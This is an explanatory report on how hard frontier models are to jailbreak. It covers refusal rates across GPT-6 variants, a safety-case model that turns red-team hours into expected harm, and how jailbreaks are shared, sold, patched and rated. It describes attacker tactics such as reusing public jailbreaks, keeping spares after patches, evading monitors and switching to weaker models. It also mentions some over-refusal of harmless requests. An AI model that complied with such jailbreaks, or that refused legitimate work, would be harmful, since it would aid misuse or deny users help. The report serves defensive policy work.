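OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra credits the improvement to new robustness training techniques. Astra is also much more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, so comparing them can't show whether the training or the added capability was responsible. The smaller GPT-6 models help separate the two effects, since OpenAI says it used the same types of data and training for the whole family.

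GPT-6 Luna scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test that OpenAI uses for its "High" level of biological capability, yet it refused 73.8% of the high-risk biological attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. OpenAI judged GPT-6 Sol about as capable at hacking as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it refused 79.8% of the cyber attacks, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In both cases resistance rose without a rise in the relevant capability, which suggests that training caused the gain. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's score may come from a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. Luna did refuse more of the harmless biological requests, but still only 4.2% of them, so this tendency probably explains only a small part of its gain.

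Conversely, GPT-5.6 Sol was considerably better than GPT-5.5 at AISI's simulated network attack, but its refusal rate was almost the same for cyber attacks and lower for high-risk biological attacks.

Among models that have had robustness training, the more capable ones may still be harder to jailbreak. In biology, the three GPT-6 models' resistance to jailbreaks follows their general ability, with Astra first and Luna last. But Luna refused more cyber attacks than GPT-6 Sol did, even though it is clearly worse at hacking. OpenAI may also have given Astra more robustness training than the cheaper models, which would produce the same order in biology even if capability had no effect.

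A more recent test came close to changing only the safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several variants of OpenAI's November model, all built on the same checkpoint. One benchmark tested whether the models would help evade DNA-synthesis companies' screening. With the biological classifiers switched off, the first variant refused 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused 100%.

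The GPT-6.2 variants all scored between about 59% and 62% on a test of practical virology, close to GPT-6 Astra. The refusal rate therefore went from 100% to 2% and back to 100% while the model's knowledge barely changed. These were plain requests without a jailbreak, so the refusal rates don't measure how long an expert would need to overcome the refusals.

The same test also shows the classifiers' effect separately from the model's own refusals. With the production safeguards on, every variant blocked 100% of the requests throughout, even when the model alone refused almost none. SecureBio still considers the model's refusals important, since attackers may get past the classifiers and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted customers.

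OpenAI's classifiers were also the main defence for GPT-5.6, at least in biology, where the model alone failed to resist nearly all the attacks in the biological sets. In hacking, OpenAI's best jailbreak let Sol complete most of its tasks only when blocking was turned off. The model and the attack were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the safeguards around the model. Anthropic's researchers found a similar effect when they replayed attackers' prompts from the company's 2024 bounty with and without classifiers.

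The evidence that reasoning makes models harder to break is the weakest. OpenAI says that models that think before answering can follow its policies more closely and resist attempts to get round them. But in the 2025 competition, switching on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally more robust, and letting o3-mini reason for longer made almost no difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons, was no more robust than the Gemini models in the benchmark that didn't. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* calls these results inconclusive and notes that earlier research had found a benefit. It suggests that extra reasoning helps only if the model uses it to look for signs of an attack.

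OpenAI's 2026 scores are consistent with that. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reason before they answer, yet about nine in ten of the high-risk biological attacks still succeeded against them. Reasoning may well make robustness training more effective, since the model can apply what it has learned before it answers, but these scores can't show whether it does. Testing this would require comparing one trained model at different levels of reasoning effort under the same attacks.

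Capability and investment also partly overlap as causes. OpenAI's automated attackers and the monitor that judges suspicious conversations are language models, so better models improve both. Progress in AI can therefore make jailbreaks take longer to find, but only in models whose developers spend the money and computing time to use it for defence.

Resistance has also fallen between versions. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Instant, which answers without lengthy reasoning, scored lower on a jailbreak test than GPT-5.1 Instant, while the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 improved on its predecessor. Marking errors explained some of the decline, but the rest looked like a real loss of resistance to certain requests for illicit help. Resistance fell again in November 2026, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI found that both new models were less resistant to jailbreaks and partly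 compensated by adjusting their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. They were also the most capable models for cybersecurity that OpenAI had released.

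## From hours of effort to the risk of misuse

To estimate harm from the number of hours a red team needed to jailbreak a system, a developer also needs to know how many people would try to misuse the system, how long they would keep trying, and how much better they would do with a jailbroken model than without one. In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues, a group of AISI staff and outside researchers, showed how to combine these numbers in an example safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs was written for a hypothetical developer, so it doesn't estimate the risk from any real product.

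### From evasion time to expected harm

The attackers in the safety case are novices, with little or no experience in the subject and less than $30,000 to spend. A project counts as an attempt only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks.

The developer starts with a set of harmful requests that experts consider representative of such a project. Red teamers try to get the model to answer them, and each answer scores between 0 and 1 depending on how helpful it is compared with the unsafeguarded baseline. For each red teamer, the developer plots a curve of the number of requests answered against the time spent evading the safeguards, whereas AISI's published timings give a single point.

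Next, the developer works out how much the safeguards would slow an attacker down. Suppose an attacker would send *Q* useful requests a day to an unsafeguarded model, and getting *r* requests past the safeguards takes *E*(*r*) days in total. Work that would have taken *r*/*Q* days now takes *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, with the same chance of success.

Some attackers will give up before then. If *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* the expected damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) the chance of success after *t* days and *f*(*t*) the distribution of how long novices are willing to work, the expected damage per year is

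*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The developer calculates this twice, once with the safeguarded assistant available and once without it. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds. The developer releases the assistant only if that risk is below a threshold.

An invented example shows how the time spent jailbreaking affects the result. Suppose a project takes 100 seven-hour working days with a model that has no safeguards, and half of the remaining attackers give up every 50 days.

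| Jailbreaking the attacker has to do | Days added | Attackers who finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 25% |
| One 7-hour jailbreak that works throughout | 1 | 24.7% |
| A new 7-hour jailbreak for every 10 days of work | 10 | 21.8% |
| One 70-hour jailbreak that works throughout | 10 | 21.8% |
| A new 70-hour jailbreak for every 10 days of work | 100 | 6.3% |

A seven-hour jailbreak that works for the whole project deters only about one in 70 of the attackers who would otherwise have finished. In this model, jailbreaking deters many people only if it takes a long time compared with the rest of the project, or if they have to do it repeatedly.

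### What the developer measures and what experts judge

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Time needed to get requests past the safeguards | Red-team measurements |
| Time lost to account bans | A separate red team, with experts adjusting for illegal methods that testers can't use |
| Chance of success with an unsafeguarded model, and useful requests per day | Experts' estimates, based on tests of the model's abilities |
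| Chance of success without the assistant | Experts' estimates |
| Attempts per year, time novices will invest and damage per success | Experts' estimates |
| Whether the test requests represent a real project | Experts' judgement |

Most of the inputs are therefore judgements, and errors in them can easily outweigh errors in the timings. If novices make ten times as many attempts as the experts estimated, the risk is also ten times the estimate.

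Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally more helpful than no model. They acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false and suggest choosing cautious values to compensate. Too much caution, however, could raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

One of these assumptions is that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. But an attacker might also give up for fear that the company will report them to the police, which would make safeguards more effective than the model implies. Another assumption is that attempts are independent. If attackers share jailbreaks, this is false and the model may underestimate the risk.

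### Novices can copy

Like AISI with its seven-hour result, the safety case assumes that a novice would need longer than the red teamers did.

A novice who gets a jailbreak from someone else doesn't need the expert's skill. In May 2026, FAR.AI found that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, 98% to 100% of the time. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model still worked without changes.

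Antipov (2026) reports in *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник* that cybercriminals had begun testing and distributing a way around Claude's restrictions, and that one hacker had turned a jailbreak into a commercial service. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak AI models for help with weapons and attacks.

Suppose one person spends seven hours finding a jailbreak and 100 people use it. That is about four minutes of effort per user, and doubling the search to 14 hours would raise it to only about eight. How long the jailbreak keeps working matters much more. If the developer takes 30 days to patch it, the 100 users get a combined 3,000 days of access, but if the patch takes one day, they get 100.

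After a patch, somebody may start looking for another jailbreak. If they search continuously and share what they find immediately, the fraction of time that a working jailbreak is available equals the time to patch one divided by the total time to find and patch one.

| Time to find a jailbreak | Available if patches take 30 days | Available if patches take 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 99% | 77% |
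| 70 hours | 91% | 26% |

When patches are slow, a jailbreak is available more than 90% of the time even if finding one takes ten times as long. Patching within a day reduces that availability more, and also makes a longer search time much more effective at reducing it. But someone who keeps a spare jailbreak ready can switch to it after each patch and always have one that works.

Sharing also makes a jailbreak easier to detect. If each user has a 2% chance per day of alerting the developer, a jailbreak with one user goes unnoticed for 50 days on average, while one with 100 users has an 87% chance of discovery on the first day. An attacker can therefore save effort by using a shared jailbreak that probably won't last, or spend the effort to develop a private one that might. This trade-off exists only if the developer's monitoring works and somebody acts on the alerts.

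If each of the 100 users paid $500 for the jailbreak, the finder would earn $50,000, the same as OpenAI's bounty. The hypothetical developer in the safety case tries to prevent such sales by paying people who report jailbreaks, and by buying jailbreaks on black markets once the price falls to what a novice could afford.

### How fast a patch has to come

The same hypothetical developer updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours using newly discovered jailbreaks. If a jailbreak still works after these updates, the developer allows itself a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

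To check whether a month was soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to rise above the threshold, because novices still had months of work to do after the safeguards failed. A month would be too slow if a jailbreak let people cause large-scale harm within days, and Clymer and colleagues leave that case as an open problem. It is probably more of a concern for hacking than for biology, since an attacker can use a working exploit immediately.

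The simulation measures time from when the jailbreak becomes available, but a developer can respond only after learning about it. An attacker who works alone and avoids the monitors could operate for much of the three months before anybody notices.

Companies also disagree about how quickly anyone can fix a jailbreak. Google says this takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it relies on reporting tools built into its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Both views may be right, since blocking a known class doesn't prevent new ones.

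Some reported jailbreaks may never be fixed. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave want an independent body to publish how long each company takes to fix jailbreaks. Without this data, outsiders can't estimate how long an average jailbreak keeps working, even when they know how many hours it took to find.

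### Bans, feedback and deadlines

An ordinary attacker lacks the grey-box access that many testers have, and may lose accounts while searching for a jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring how much time bans would add without banning the red team. The developer tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds the replacement time to their total. A second team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. If a seven-hour search would have led to three bans and each account takes two days to replace, the search would take an outsider about a week.

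Real attackers, however, have no deadline, and there may be many of them. Suppose a novice needs 700 hours on average to find a jailbreak, 100 times as long as an expert. If 100 novices search independently and each has the same constant chance of success per hour, the first will succeed after about seven hours on average. That novice could then share the jailbreak with the other 99.

This calculation exaggerates the danger if most novices would never find a jailbreak, however long they tried, or if they all try the same ideas. Bounty results suggest both are common. Even so, a test of a few people over a few weeks can't show what a large public will find in a year. Under the safety case, the red team therefore continues for months after launch and may search social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets. If a good jailbreak starts circulating, the testers should need less time to break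 the model, which would alert the developer.

### When the model complies but gets it wrong

Even occasional errors in a jailbroken model's answers add up over a long procedure. If a procedure has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are right is 36%. A novice may also lose weeks to a mistake that an expert would have spotted.

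Clymer and colleagues consider penalizing red teamers for such mistakes. In the most realistic version of their test, red teamers don't know the correct answers and receive a heavy penalty for each wrong one they submit. The main safety case uses an easier version, in which they can resubmit without penalty, at most about once every five minutes. The easier version will tend to make jailbreaks look more useful than they would be to a novice, whose mistakes show up only in the laboratory.

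On the other hand, a novice can ask the jailbroken model what went wrong. AISI found that by 2025 the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts on its questions about troubleshooting experiments. It also found that non-experts who used frontier models to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one as people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI doesn't give the two groups' success rates, but if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that ratio would mean 54% of the AI group did.

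Writing a feasible protocol is easier than carrying it out. But AISI also reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. Inaccurate answers therefore protect against misuse less than they once did, at least when a jailbreak leaves the model's abilities mostly intact.

In hacking they protect even less. An attacker can run an exploit to see whether it works, and discard the failures at little cost.

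### Turning to a weaker model

Attackers can also choose a different model. FAR.AI therefore argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the least protected leading model sets the level of safety for all of them. Two of the four models it tested cost under $300 to jailbreak. Open-weight models are another option. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) report that the leading open-weight model gave a violating answer to 44% of 1,849 cyber misuse prompts, compared with less than 16% for every closed frontier model and less than 1% for the best two.

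How much this matters depends on how much worse the alternative is. In the invented example, suppose a weaker model needs no jailbreak but would stretch the 100-day project to 130 days. Once jailbreaking the stronger model takes more than 30 days, attackers will switch to the weaker one. About 16% of them will then finish the project, no matter how good the stronger model's safeguards become. If the weaker model can't do the job at all, strong safeguards on the leading model keep their full value.

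Substitutes also make a jailbreak of the leading model less harmful, because attackers gain less that they couldn't get elsewhere. A company can't fairly use this argument to excuse a jailbreak while also claiming that its safeguards prevent a lot of harm.

Attackers can also combine models, using a leading model for the parts of a task that its safeguards permit and a weaker one for the rest. Trajectory Labs did something similar when it completed four exploits with a second model's help.

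### The adaptation buffer

Safeguards on leading models can't keep a dangerous capability out of reach forever, because building a model with the same capability gets cheaper over time. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, notes that tasks requiring a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which defenders know what bad actors will soon be able to do.

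AISI uses the same term for what strong safeguards can achieve. If the most capable and widely used systems are hard to misuse, defenders have more time to fix software, strengthen governance and prepare society in other ways before attackers can easily get the capability.

The length of the buffer depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. AISI put the gap at four to eight months in December 2025, using outside data, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put it at less than a year. A poorly defended closed model can end the buffer sooner. For example, if a well-defended model gains a dangerous capability in January and an open-weight model gains it in September, defenders have eight months, but they have only two if a rival closed model that anyone can jailbreak in ten minutes gains it in March.

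The buffer may also end at different times for different attackers. If a team with AISI's skills can jailbreak the first model within hours, it gets the capability in January. Novices may have to wait until somebody shares a jailbreak or a less protected model comes out. If experts take a long time to jailbreak a model, that is therefore evidence of a longer buffer against novices, but it is not much of an obstacle to a capable state.

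Developers of open-weight models might lengthen the buffer by removing dangerous material from the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well for open-weight protein models and did little damage to their other abilities, but that further training by users might undo it.

### Reporting and rating jailbreaks after Fable 5

The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed what can happen when a company and a government have no agreed way to judge a jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recounts that when Anthropic didn't immediately fix the reported jailbreak and disable access, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic then withdrew it from the public altogether.

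The government later lifted the restrictions. According to Quartz, Anthropic said the industry lacked a consistent way to evaluate and respond to jailbreaks, and that the company was working on one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic also promised selected government partners more early access to future models.

Anthropic's draft scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders score four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to turn into a working attack, and how easy it is to obtain. They add the scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, they stop at CJS-0.

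The hours experts need to find a jailbreak affect only the last of these scores. A jailbreak that takes months to find can still rate above CJS-0 if it would be very useful to malicious users, which seems sensible because it could leak once someone finds it. Anthropic had found that other models could produce the same demonstration as the Amazon bypass, so the bypass would presumably score low even though it was easy to find. Graders at the Commerce Department might have scored it differently.

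In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) compares the system to CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws, and reports that the Forum's ratings also take into account a jailbreak's scope and ease of deployment.

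A shared scale would make ratings easier to compare, but it wouldn't settle who assigns them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's draft but want an independent clearinghouse to assign the ratings, notify every affected company at once and let researchers publish after a limited period. They would model it on CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. The tool still depends on AI companies choosing to respond, and they have a reason not to, since a written record of a known risk could help someone suing them.

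### Red-team evidence in company policies and law

Leading developers publish frameworks for deciding when a model needs extra safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes a process in which a company sets capability thresholds, tests whether a model has reached them, and adds safeguards if the model could otherwise enable serious harm. It acknowledges that both the thresholds and the safeguards are hard to get right for cyberattacks.

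Red-team results help a company argue that its safeguards are good enough. When OpenAI decided it could release GPT-6 Astra under its framework, it cited the model's refusals of jailbreaks and the company's continuing red teaming, but gave no number of expert hours. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims to justify releases with safety cases showing that the risk of misuse is tolerably low. If a model lacks dangerous abilities, the safety case can rest on that alone. If it has them, the company must show that its safeguards work, and a measurement of attackers' effort would be useful evidence.

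No law or company framework appears to set a minimum number of red-team hours. METR has published a template for company frameworks that draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and partly on SB-53, California's frontier AI transparency law. According to METR's summary, the template's August 2025 version includes independent outside assessments and sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents based on their severity. If regulators used a common jailbreak rating to set such deadlines, the rating could determine how quickly a company must report a jailbreak, and the hours needed to find it would have only a small influence.
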